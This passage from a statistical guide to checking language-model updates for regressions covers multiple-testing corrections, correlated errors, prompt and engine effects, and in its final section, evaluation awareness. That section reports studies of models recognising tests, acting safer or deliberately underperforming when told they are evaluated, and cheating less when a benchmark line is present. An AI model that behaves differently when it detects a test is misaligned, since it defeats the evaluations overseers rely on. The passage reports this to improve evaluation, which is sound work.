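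The developer doesn't know the best stake in advance, so a simple betting rule will do somewhat worse than the table shows. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) reduces this loss with a rule that recalculates the stake after every item, based on the money still needed and the number of items left, and stops betting once it reaches the target. In simulations with 8 to 256 pass/fail results, the resulting intervals were nearly as narrow as the best exact ones. Ordinary t-test intervals were sometimes narrower still, but their coverage was significantly lower than claimed.

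Betting bounds are most attractive for graded scores, where no exact binomial calculation exists. Their extra width is also easier to accept when the bounds are simultaneous. In the running example, the betting bound is about 55% wider than the Gaussian bound for a single benchmark, but about 28% wider when that benchmark is one of 40.

### Splitting the error budget

A developer can use exact bounds for the rare harms and Gaussian bounds for everything else. Suppose 8 of the 40 benchmarks measure rare harms. The developer allows a total error probability of 1% for these eight, or 0.125% each, and uses a max-statistic to set bounds for the other 32 with a joint error probability of 4%. The chance that any of the 40 bounds is wrong is then at most 1% + 4% = 5%, however the errors in the two groups are related. The 4% is approximate because it relies on the Gaussian approximation.

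The split barely widens the bounds for the 32 ordinary benchmarks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their critical value is 2.86, compared with 2.83 for all 40 benchmarks together, which adds about 0.04 points to each bound. Raising the total error probability for the rare harms from 1% to 2.5% would also make little difference, lowering the bound for no failures in 300 trials from 2.2% to 1.9%.

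The developer has to assign benchmarks to the two groups before seeing the candidate's results, for example from the incumbent's past failure rates. Arawjo's threshold of five observations is too low, since the Gaussian bound was still badly wrong with 15 expected failures. It is better to use exact bounds wherever the incumbent fails so rarely that a worsening as large as the margin would consist almost entirely of new failures. If it is unclear which group a benchmark belongs in, the developer can put it in the exact group and report the larger of its exact and Gaussian bounds, which cannot make a miss more likely.

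The release decision needs no split. Each non-inferiority test can use its own method at the 5% level.

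## When does a max-statistic find a regression that an average misses?

A developer can test for regressions using either the largest change across the benchmarks or the average change. The max test raises an alarm if the largest of the 40 standardised changes exceeds 3.016. The pooled test raises an alarm if the sum of the 40 standardised changes, divided by √40, exceeds 1.645. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate if the update changed nothing and the errors are independent.

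Suppose the update makes every benchmark worse by one standard error, or 1.4 points. The pooled result rises by 40/√40 = 6.3 standard errors, so the pooled test is almost certain to detect the regression. Each benchmark has a 2.2% chance of exceeding the max test's threshold of 3.016, so the max test has a 59% chance of detecting at least one. If instead one benchmark gets worse by four standard errors (5.7 points) and the other 39 stay the same, the pooled result rises by 4/√40 = 0.6 standard errors. The pooled test detects this regression 16% of the time, and the max test detects it 85% of the time.

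Fisher's method is a compromise between the maximum and the average. The developer computes a p-value for each benchmark and adds up −2 ln(p) across benchmarks. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 1.4 to the total and a p-value of 0.001 contributes 13.8, so one extreme result counts for much more than it does in an average. With 40 independent benchmarks and no true change, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with 80 degrees of freedom and exceeds 101.9 only 5% of the time.

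| True worsening | Max test | Pooled test | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 benchmarks, by 1 standard error | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 benchmarks, by 2 standard errors | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 benchmark, by 4 standard errors | 85% | 16% | 42% |

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) calls these patterns dense and sparse, and uses the distinction as the main guide to choosing a test. *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) proves that sums of squares have good power against dense changes, even when each change is far too small to pass a Bonferroni threshold. The pooled test also does well against dense changes. If every benchmark worsens by 0.56 points, it has 80% power, compared with 16% for the max test.

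Improvements on other benchmarks can hide a regression from the pooled test. If one benchmark worsens by four standard errors while the other 39 each improve by half a standard error, the pooled test raises an alarm for about one in 50,000 such updates, while the max test raises one for 84% of them. A safety check should catch this kind of update, so an average is a poor choice as the only test. The pooled test also doesn't identify which benchmark got worse.

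The pooled test's advantage against widespread damage depends on the benchmarks' errors being independent, because averaging can't remove an error that all the benchmarks share. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5 and both tests allowed for it, the pooled test would detect a one-standard-error worsening on every benchmark 40% of the time, and the max test would detect it 35% of the time. The pooled test would detect the single large regression 7% of the time, and the max test 88%.

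A developer that doesn't know which pattern to expect can run both tests at 2.5% each, which keeps the total false alarm rate at or below 5%. With independent errors, the pair would detect the single large regression about 79% of the time and the widespread one almost always. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a sum of squares and a maximum become independent as the number of variables grows, if the correlations are weak. The two kinds of test therefore provide largely separate evidence.

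### Three tests on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues applied all three approaches to language models that had been compressed to run more cheaply. They start with the exact test on each benchmark's flips described earlier, which is called the one-sided McNemar test. With 17 flips for the worse and 4 for the better, the p-value is the chance of at least 17 heads in 21 coin tosses, or 0.36%. (Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, extend this test to an incumbent that the developer picked as the best of several on the same items.)

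Their pooled test runs one McNemar test on the flips from all the benchmarks combined, so every item has the same weight. Their max-drop test standardises each benchmark's share of flips that are for the worse and takes the largest result. They then simulate a coin toss for every flip, record the largest standardised result, and repeat. The p-value is the share of simulations with a maximum at least as large as the observed one. The third test is Fisher's method.

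The 25,282 items came from six benchmarks, ranging from 541 items in IFEval, a test of following instructions, to 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The researchers also applied the tests to their four reruns of the unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in which 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores had flipped. No test flagged any of the reruns, and the smallest of the twelve p-values was 0.56. Four reruns are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since even a test with a 15% rate would flag none of them about half the time. The researchers' simulations of unchanged models provide better evidence. Each test's false alarm rate stayed at or below about 5% in these simulations, which used 1,000 runs per setting.

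The compressed models gave more varied results. The table shows the p-values for four of them.

| Model and compression | Fall in accuracy | Pooled | Max-drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 points | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, 8-bit working memory | 0.79 points | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 points | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
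| 70B, 8-bit working memory | 0.29 points | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

In the first row, the maximum found a change that the average missed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8B model with 8-bit weights had 17 flips for the worse and 4 for the better. On MMLU-Pro, it had 138 for the worse and 163 for the better, which more than offset the fall on GPQA. Across all six benchmarks, 577 flips were for the worse and 549 for the better, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

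In the last row, the pooled test gave the smallest p-value even though MMLU-Pro alone accounted for 56 of the net 58 answers that the 70B model lost. The pooled test did well because MMLU-Pro supplied 59% of the items in that comparison. So an average can detect damage to a single benchmark if that benchmark is large enough. In a safety evaluation, the benchmarks for the most serious harms may be among the smallest, and a pooled test would give them the least weight.

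The pooled test has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on how the developer groups the items. Splitting MMLU-Pro by subject would change the max-drop and Fisher p-values but not the pooled one. A developer that uses the max-drop test or Fisher's method therefore has to choose the grouping before seeing the results.

Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests has a p-value below 5%. This rule can detect both patterns of damage, but its false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. They note that the actual rate is usually lower because the three tests often agree. Testing each at 1.67% would keep the overall rate to at most 5%. That stricter threshold would still flag the 8B model with 8-bit weights, but not the 70B model with the 0.29-point fall.

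The researchers tested 17 variants, counting the four reruns. If all 17 had been harmless, each test alone would have produced 0.85 false alarms on average. Bonferroni correction for 17 variants and three tests lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. Six of the eight flagged variants have p-values below that. The other two, in the first and last rows of the table, do not, so the evidence that compression damaged them is much weaker.

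The max-drop simulation uses separate coin tosses for each benchmark, so it treats the benchmarks as independent. That is reasonable for benchmarks with separate items, apart from any effect of shared run conditions. If benchmarks share items and their errors are positively correlated, this mostly reduces the max test's power somewhat. Assuming independence would do more harm in the pooled test, where the false alarm rate would be 36% with 40 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5 between errors. Fisher's method has the same weakness. The remedy is to swap the version labels for all of an item's scores together, as in the permutation method described earlier.

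Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items that never flip, since they add nothing to these tests. When they ran the 8B model ten times with some randomness, 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro items got the same score every time. The remaining items contained 86% of the flips under one form of compression and 89% under another. Removing items saves money on a general ability test, but it is risky for safety benchmarks, where a new failure would be most alarming on an item that the incumbent always passes.

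### Change inside a benchmark

A benchmark's score is an average over items, so improvements on some items can hide regressions on others. A max-statistic over benchmarks can't detect these regressions because it is computed from the benchmark averages.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for item-level changes in a preregistered comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro items ten times. Llama improved by 1.6 points overall and Qwen by 2.8. Cacioli classified an item as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by more than 1.96 times an estimated measurement error. By this rule, 306 items improved and 254 got worse between the two Qwen versions. Qwen got worse in law and Llama in physics, although both improved on average.

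The true number of changed items is probably lower. Cacioli used a single measurement error for all items in a comparison. Most items always passed or always failed, which made the estimated error so small that the rule counted a change of two passes out of ten as reliable. An item that both versions pass half the time would show a difference at least that large about 50% of the time by chance.

Cacioli's check against chance doesn't resolve this. The study reports that the number of worsened Qwen items did not exceed the chance threshold of 299. That threshold is what would result if a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 560 changes, so the check appears to test only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. (For Llama, the study gives two conflicting totals for the changed items, 426 and 591.)

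Xu and Wu (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each on 900 items in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. They then repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shuffling the individual runs between the two versions being compared. In every comparison, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed items.

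In all nine comparisons, results reliably improved on some items and reliably worsened on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, while results on 6% of the problems reliably worsened. The researchers chose benchmarks on which the models passed many items only some of the time, so the share of items with reliable changes would probably be lower on an ordinary benchmark.

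Comparing a single random run from each version showed a change from correct to incorrect in only 87 of the 202 cases in which an item got reliably worse. In 105 cases the two runs had the same score, and in ten the score changed from incorrect to correct.

These studies test the pass rate on individual prompts, while the bounds in the running example concern the average over all the prompts that a benchmark represents. Many items can change without any regression on the benchmark. Item-level testing requires many responses (Xu and Wu needed 135,000 to test 900 items on three models), but it is worthwhile when a single prompt matters by itself, such as a specific request for weapon instructions. A developer that uses repeated runs for a benchmark-level test should first average them for each item. Kübler and colleagues point out that treating every run as a new item can make the p-value arbitrarily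 small without any new information.

### Accepting a share of false alarms

With hundreds of items to test, Xu and Wu controlled the false discovery rate instead of the familywise error rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, counted as zero if there are no discoveries. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a 5% rate and m tests, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and reports the tests with the k smallest p-values as discoveries.

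Without correction, eight of the 17 max-drop p-values from Kübler and colleagues are below 5%. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the eighth smallest, 4.6%, is above its limit of 8 × 5%/17 = 2.4%. The seventh, 1.36%, is below its limit of 2.1%, so the procedure flags seven variants. Bonferroni would flag only five.

The procedure's p-value limit rises as more effects are detected. If 20 of 40 benchmarks have very small p-values, the limit for the twentieth is 2.5%, compared with Bonferroni's 0.125%. But if only one benchmark got worse, its p-value usually has to meet nearly the same limit as under Bonferroni. Controlling the false discovery rate therefore helps little in finding the single regression that a max-statistic is meant to detect. If nothing got worse, every claimed regression is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

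The guarantee covers the list as a whole and doesn't identify which claims are false. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) makes this point about its own 166 tests, of which 77 remained significant. The procedure also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit with artificially planted effects, the procedure found more of these effects than Bonferroni did, but a much smaller share of what it flagged was correct.

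*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of false discovery rate control that is valid under any dependence. It covers systems in which one AI model searches for patterns in another's behaviour, which could help with problems like the GPT-4o flattery that no benchmark measured. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing search methods were false. Replacing p-values with e-values brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. E-values work like the imaginary money in the betting bounds and average at most 1 if the pattern isn't real.

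After a model update, controlling the false discovery rate works well for listing possible problems for staff to investigate, because a few false leads do little harm. It is much less suitable for listing safe benchmarks. If the developer named 38 benchmarks as safe, a 5% false discovery rate would be compatible with about two of them being unsafe.

### Borrowing information across benchmarks

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives more precise estimates overall but loses the error guarantees for each individual benchmark. It assumes that the true changes on the benchmarks come from a common distribution, so the result on one benchmark helps estimate the changes on the others. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used this approach to compare two classifiers across many datasets and found that it had lower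 estimation error than treating each dataset separately.

Suppose the true changes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a benchmark has an estimated change d with standard error s. The model's estimate for that benchmark is

μ + w(d − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the common mean. In the running example s² is 2. If μ is 0 and τ is 1 point, then w is 1/3, and an estimated worsening of 3 points shrinks to 1 point. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.82 points instead of 1.41, so a one-sided 95% bound lies 1.3 points above the estimate instead of 2.3.

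The same shrinkage can hide an isolated regression. If one benchmark has an estimated worsening of 5.7 points, the model shrinks the estimate to 1.9 points, with an upper bound of 3.2 and only a 9% probability that the worsening exceeds the 3-point margin. If the true worsening is 5.7 points, the upper bound will almost never reach it. The bounds hold 95% of the time on average across benchmarks that follow the assumed distribution, but they can hold much less often for a benchmark that does not follow it. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink such outliers less, although a developer with only 40 benchmarks has little data for choosing its shape.

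*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The package is designed for evaluations with very little data, such as agent tasks that can cost hundreds of dollars each, where partial pooling may be the only way to get usable estimates. It can also model several levels at once, such as repeated runs within items and items within subject areas.

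According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page, the method extends to more models or benchmarks "without requiring statistical adjustments". This is true of probability statements about each benchmark, provided the assumed distribution is right, but the statements are less likely to all be true at once. If each of 40 benchmarks has a 99% probability of being within its margin and the uncertainties are independent, the probability that all 40 are is only 67%. The developer can calculate this joint probability as the share of the statistical model's simulated draws in which every benchmark is within its margin.

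Checking an update would require two changes to the published examples. When Luettgau and colleagues compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they model the number of correct answers on each benchmark without matching the items, which loses the precision that pairing provides. They also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A smaller evaluation could make equivalence easier to claim, because an interval based on less data is wider and can more easily contain the other. A developer should instead model the paired differences and compare the resulting upper bound with the margin.

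## What changes when every benchmark tests the same model?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many* (2026) compared the scores of 421 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, with every pair positively correlated. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. These correlations come from differences between models, while a confidence bound is about one fixed pair of versions. A developer would therefore usually be wrong to infer from them that the 40 errors in its own evaluation are strongly correlated, and to use a critical value far below Šidák's 3.016.

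### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Suppose a developer looks back over many past updates. Call the incumbent and candidate in one update V, and call the estimated changes on two benchmarks d₁ and d₂. The law of total covariance splits their covariance into two parts:

Cov(d₁, d₂) = E[ Cov(d₁, d₂ | V) ] + Cov( E[d₁ | V], E[d₂ | V] ).

The first part is the covariance that remains when the two versions are held fixed. It is zero if the benchmarks have separate, independently drawn items and independent scoring noise, because d₁ and d₂ then share no randomness. In the second part, E[d₁ | V] is the true change δ₁ for that pair of versions, so this part is the covariance between the true changes. It can be large because some updates make a model better or worse at almost everything.

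The estimation errors are d₁ − δ₁ and d₂ − δ₂. Subtracting the true changes removes the second part, so the errors have zero covariance. Once the versions are fixed, the errors are also independent, because they come from separate random draws.

For example, suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points across updates and a correlation of 0.8 between benchmarks. With the running example's standard error of 1.41 points, the estimated changes would have a correlation of 0.8 × 4/(4 + 2) = 0.53. The error correlation is still zero, so a developer that used the 0.53 from its own records as the error correlation would make the same mistake as one that used a public leaderboard.

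The next table shows what happens to 40 upper bounds if the errors are independent but the developer assumes a correlation.

| Correlation assumed | Critical value | Chance that all 40 bounds hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.02 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 91% |
| 0.79, the leaderboard average | 2.50 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 62% |

The multiplier bootstrap avoids this problem because it uses item-level results for the two versions being compared. When the benchmarks have separate items, it returns a critical value near 3.016, so a developer might as well use Bonferroni.

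### What does correlate the errors

Suppose two benchmarks have n₁ and n₂ items, with m items in common, and the paired differences on the shared items have a correlation of r. Only the shared items contribute to the covariance, so the error correlation is

r × m / √(n₁n₂).

If two 500-item benchmarks share 100 items and r is 0.6, the error correlation is only 0.12. Occasional overlap between benchmarks therefore barely affects the critical value.

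Metrics computed from the same responses share every item, so their error correlation is the full r. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) took 14 metrics from six benchmarks. Four of the metrics came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions have a clear answer, and for others the only correct answer is "unknown". The researchers reported accuracy on each kind as well as overall. If the two kinds are equally common and equally noisy, the error in overall accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the error on each kind. Before testing for significance, the researchers dropped three metrics that they had calculated from other metrics. Some of the remaining 11 still overlapped. For example, two of them scored the same trivia answers in different ways.

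Safety audits also often take several scores from the same transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes audits of Anthropic's Claude models in which a judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) rates each transcript on several dimensions. If one strange conversation raises the scores for both deception and recklessness, the errors in those scores rise together. The judge's mistakes can add to this correlation.

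Metrics scored on the same response can also have negatively correlated errors, since a refusal may improve a harmfulness score and worsen a helpfulness score. Šidák's guarantee for one-sided bounds doesn't cover this case, but Bonferroni and the bootstrap with one multiplier per item do.

### Shifts that affect a whole run

The bootstrap can't detect an error that affects every item in a run. The prompt wording, the harness (the software that presents the items and scores the responses) and the hardware can each change a score, and testing more items under the same conditions won't remove the effect.

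In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared six inference engines, the software that runs a model, while keeping the model weights, prompts and hardware the same. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on school maths problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, another popular engine. Its vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points across engines, nearly three times the running example's margin. Much of Ollama's effect came from its default settings. Turning off its penalty for repeated words recovered 11.7 points on the maths problems.

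Running both versions on the same engine cancels only the part of the engine's effect that they share, and the rest remains in the paired difference. Switching from the reference engine to Ollama lowered the DeepSeek model's score on those maths problems by 16.6 points, but lowered Qwen3 4B's by less than 0.1. The effects on two versions of one model would probably be more similar than the effects on these two quite different models. Masoudian and colleagues tested five software frameworks on three small models and also found that the effect depended strongly on the model. Even without any randomness in the responses, 46 of 132 comparisons with the reference framework were statistically significant.

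An update can also change how the model responds to a hardware limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a programming task on which some models start by installing a full set of data-science tools and, under tight memory limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. If an update changed this habit, the score would change for a reason that has little to do with ability. On a test of dangerous ability, a candidate that had started installing the tools would look safer than it is.

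A simple model shows how much such shifts affect the bounds. Suppose each estimated change is

d = δ + U + ε,

where ε is the usual sampling error, independent across benchmarks, and U is a random shift that is the same for all 40 benchmarks in a run. Let U have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For a rough sense of scale, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tried six wordings of the instructions that precede a test. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU had a standard deviation of 0.78% of its mean, or about 0.5 points at an accuracy of 65%.

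The developer's standard error includes ε but not U. With 10,000 items per benchmark and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.32 points, so the unseen shift is typically larger than the error the developer allowed for. The last column shows how often all 40 bounds hold when the developer uses Šidák's critical value and believes the coverage is 95%.

| Items per benchmark | Standard error | Distance from estimate to bound | Actual coverage |
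|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.41 points | 4.3 points | 92% |
| 2,190 | 0.68 points | 2.0 points | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | 0.95 points | 70% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 points | 0.30 points | 57% |

Adding benchmark items lowers coverage because it narrows the bounds without reducing the shift. With unlimited items, coverage would fall to 50%, since the shift is equally likely to make a worsening look smaller or larger than it is.

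The shift also makes the release decision less reliable. Suppose a candidate is exactly at the non-inferiority margin on one benchmark and excellent on the others. With 10,000 items, it should pass the test on that benchmark 5% of the time, but with the shift it passes 19%. The pooled test can't average out a shared error, so it would raise a false alarm for about 43% of harmless updates.

A single run can't distinguish the shift from a real change. If U is 0.5, every benchmark appears half a point worse, just as it would if the model had really worsened by half a point on every benchmark. The bootstrap can't distinguish them either, because it subtracts the mean, which includes the shift.

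Shifts that differ between benchmarks make simultaneous bounds less reliable than shared shifts do. If each of the 40 benchmarks had an independent shift with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, coverage with 10,000 items would be only 11%, because each bound would have a separate chance of failing.

A single change could plausibly move benchmark scores together or independently. Anthropic found that extra memory and processing power raised scores on two coding benchmarks, by 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 1.54 points on SWE-bench. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the date in the hidden instructions of nine models, testing them on three multiple-choice benchmarks with every date in 2024. Accuracy varied by up to 6 points, but a given date moved two benchmarks in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

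Some of that variation could be ordinary item-level noise. On the 198-question version of GPQA, the 6-point range between the best and worst of 366 dates amounts to 12 questions. If each date flips a few borderline questions roughly at random, the range would be smaller on a benchmark with more questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports on 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores from single runs had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Here too, independent randomness on each of the benchmark's 500 tasks could produce about that much variation, and the ordinary standard error already includes such randomness.

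To measure a run-level shift, the developer has to repeat the comparison under different conditions, because repeating it under identical conditions may not reveal the shift. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice on each date, the two scores matched on every date, but its GPQA score varied by up to 4 points over a week. Anthropic recommends running coding evaluations at several times and on several days.

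If the developer knew that the common shift had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it could include this in the standard error and use the resulting correlation of 0.71. With 10,000 items, the correct distance from estimate to bound would then be 1.5 points instead of 0.95. Averaging over five independently chosen set-ups would reduce that distance to about 1.1 points. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the standard deviation of the shift from those same five set-ups, and the estimate would typically be off by about a third.

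### A ranking that depends on the prompt

*Measured or Real* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses a max-statistic to compare models while varying the prompt. Li and Ni tested 15 open models on 2,365 science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each model answered every question under 16 prompt configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They did this once with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and once with two (two-shot).

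The 15 models form 105 pairs, each compared in two shot settings, so there are 210 differences to estimate. For each of these, Li and Ni averaged the difference on every question over the 16 configurations. The two-sided critical value from these averages was 3.513, compared with 3.668 for Šidák and 3.675 for Bonferroni.

The comparisons are substantially correlated because all those in a shot setting use the same questions and many share a model. The 210 differences can vary in at most 28 independent directions, 14 for each shot setting. Even so, the max-statistic reduced the critical value by only 4%, which gives the same precision with about 9% fewer questions. The reduced critical value is what about 116 independent comparisons would require.

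The choice of prompt mattered far more than the choice of correction. Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 points ahead of Qwen2-1.5B with zero-shot prompts and 16.6 points behind with two-shot prompts. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models on four benchmarks. When they averaged the two settings before comparing the models, the method produced a single winner for 15 of the 16.

One reversal resembles a model update, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is a newer model of the same size as Qwen2-0.5B. The newer model was 6.1 points better in the zero-shot setting and 6.9 points worse in the two-shot setting, and both differences were significant after correcting for all 210 comparisons. A developer that tested only one setting would have reported either a clear improvement or a clear regression, with a valid confidence bound either way. Of the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, the newer one was better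 in both settings, by 4.6 points in zero-shot and 3.6 points in two-shot.

Llama-3.2-3B's poor result reflected the harness more than the model's knowledge, because much of the drop in accuracy came from the format of the two examples. Its two-shot accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation instead of putting them directly before the question.

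Li and Ni estimate accuracy separately for each number of examples in the prompt, because scores are reported that way, as in "two-shot accuracy". They average over prompt wordings, because scores aren't reported by wording. They declare one model the winner only if the simultaneous bounds put it ahead in both example settings. The same rule would suit a model update. If the developer reports short chats and long agent tasks separately, for example, each would get its own bounds.

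Their guarantee holds for large samples of independently drawn questions, for the 16 configurations they fixed in advance, and when every model is scored the same way. It doesn't cover new prompts, other harnesses or other tasks, so it doesn't show that a model is better in general. In a separate check, Li and Ni wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy, and only 1 of 93 established differences reversed. Full rankings were less stable. Li and Ni built confidence sets for the ranks from two wordings and checked them against the other two. In each group of tests, at most two of the six possible splits had every model's rank inside its set.

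The two versions also have to be tested on the same prompts. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using half of its 16 configurations for each side, so any winner was an error. When they averaged over the two shot settings, they still declared a winner in 18.7% of these tests. Requiring both settings to agree reduced this to 3.6%. A developer risks the same kind of error by comparing the candidate with old scores for the incumbent that were obtained with other prompts.

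### This checkpoint or the training recipe

A checkpoint is a particular set of trained weights. The bounds for a model update apply to two checkpoints, the incumbent and the candidate, and not to the training recipe, meaning the data and methods that produced the candidate. Retraining the candidate with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model, with different true changes on the benchmarks.

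For a claim about the recipe, V is random, so the second part of the law of total covariance becomes part of the error. Suppose retraining changes the true result on each benchmark with a standard deviation of 1 point, and these changes have a correlation of 0.8 between benchmarks. With 2,190 items per benchmark, the standard error is 0.68 points for the checkpoint and 1.21 points for the recipe, and the recipe errors have a correlation of 0.55 between benchmarks. The max-statistic would then be more useful, but the developer couldn't compute it from one checkpoint, because estimating how much results vary between training runs requires more than one run.

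Li and Ni measured this kind of correlation in small image-recognition networks. They computed two difficulty scores for each training image. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. Li and Ni therefore used scores from different runs to estimate how closely the underlying difficulties agreed.

The release decision needs only a claim about the checkpoint, since that is what users will get. A claim about the training recipe matters when a developer wants to say that a new method reduces sycophancy, or plans to use it for future models. Evidence for a claim about the recipe has to come from several training runs, which are expensive for a large model. If the developer retrains the candidate after the evaluation, even with the same data and code, the new checkpoint needs its own evaluation.

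### When the model recognises the test

The estimand is an average over test items, but the developer cares about how the model behaves with real users. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a bound on the test average may not be informative about its behaviour with real users.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest model did best.

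The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) examined three kinds of risky behaviour: distorting information, carrying out risky plans and deliberately underperforming. Telling the models they were being evaluated moved all three in the direction that looked safer. For underperformance, this meant doing slightly worse on the task. That would be a serious problem on a test of dangerous ability, where a low score is taken as a sign of safety.

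In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. The comparison is observational, and the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways. *SayDo* concluded that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably called for completing the task, and completed it.

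OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, which was positive if the stated purpose was right and negative if it was wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similarly varied results. In one, changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. In another, adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

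For a model update, the size of the effect matters less than whether it changes between versions. The estimated change has three parts:

change in tests = change in real use + candidate's test effect − incumbent's test effect.

If both versions behave 5 points better in tests, the effects cancel. If the update makes the model more sensitive to tests, they don't.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that this can happen. It gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The update therefore appears to reduce cheating by 46 points with the line and by 23 points without it. Peralice calls the result very tentative,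 since it comes from one task and a few days' work. The model might also have recognised the version without the line as a test.

Anthropic's own audits point to a smaller change. According to cheema, Anthropic found that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 had signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't give the direction of the effect or its size in points on any benchmark, which is cheema's main complaint.

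The item scores can't be used to correct for test recognition. The bootstrap would accurately measure the uncertainty in the change under test conditions, and more items would reduce that uncertainty. Varying the prompts and hardware helps only if some of the variations no longer look like tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

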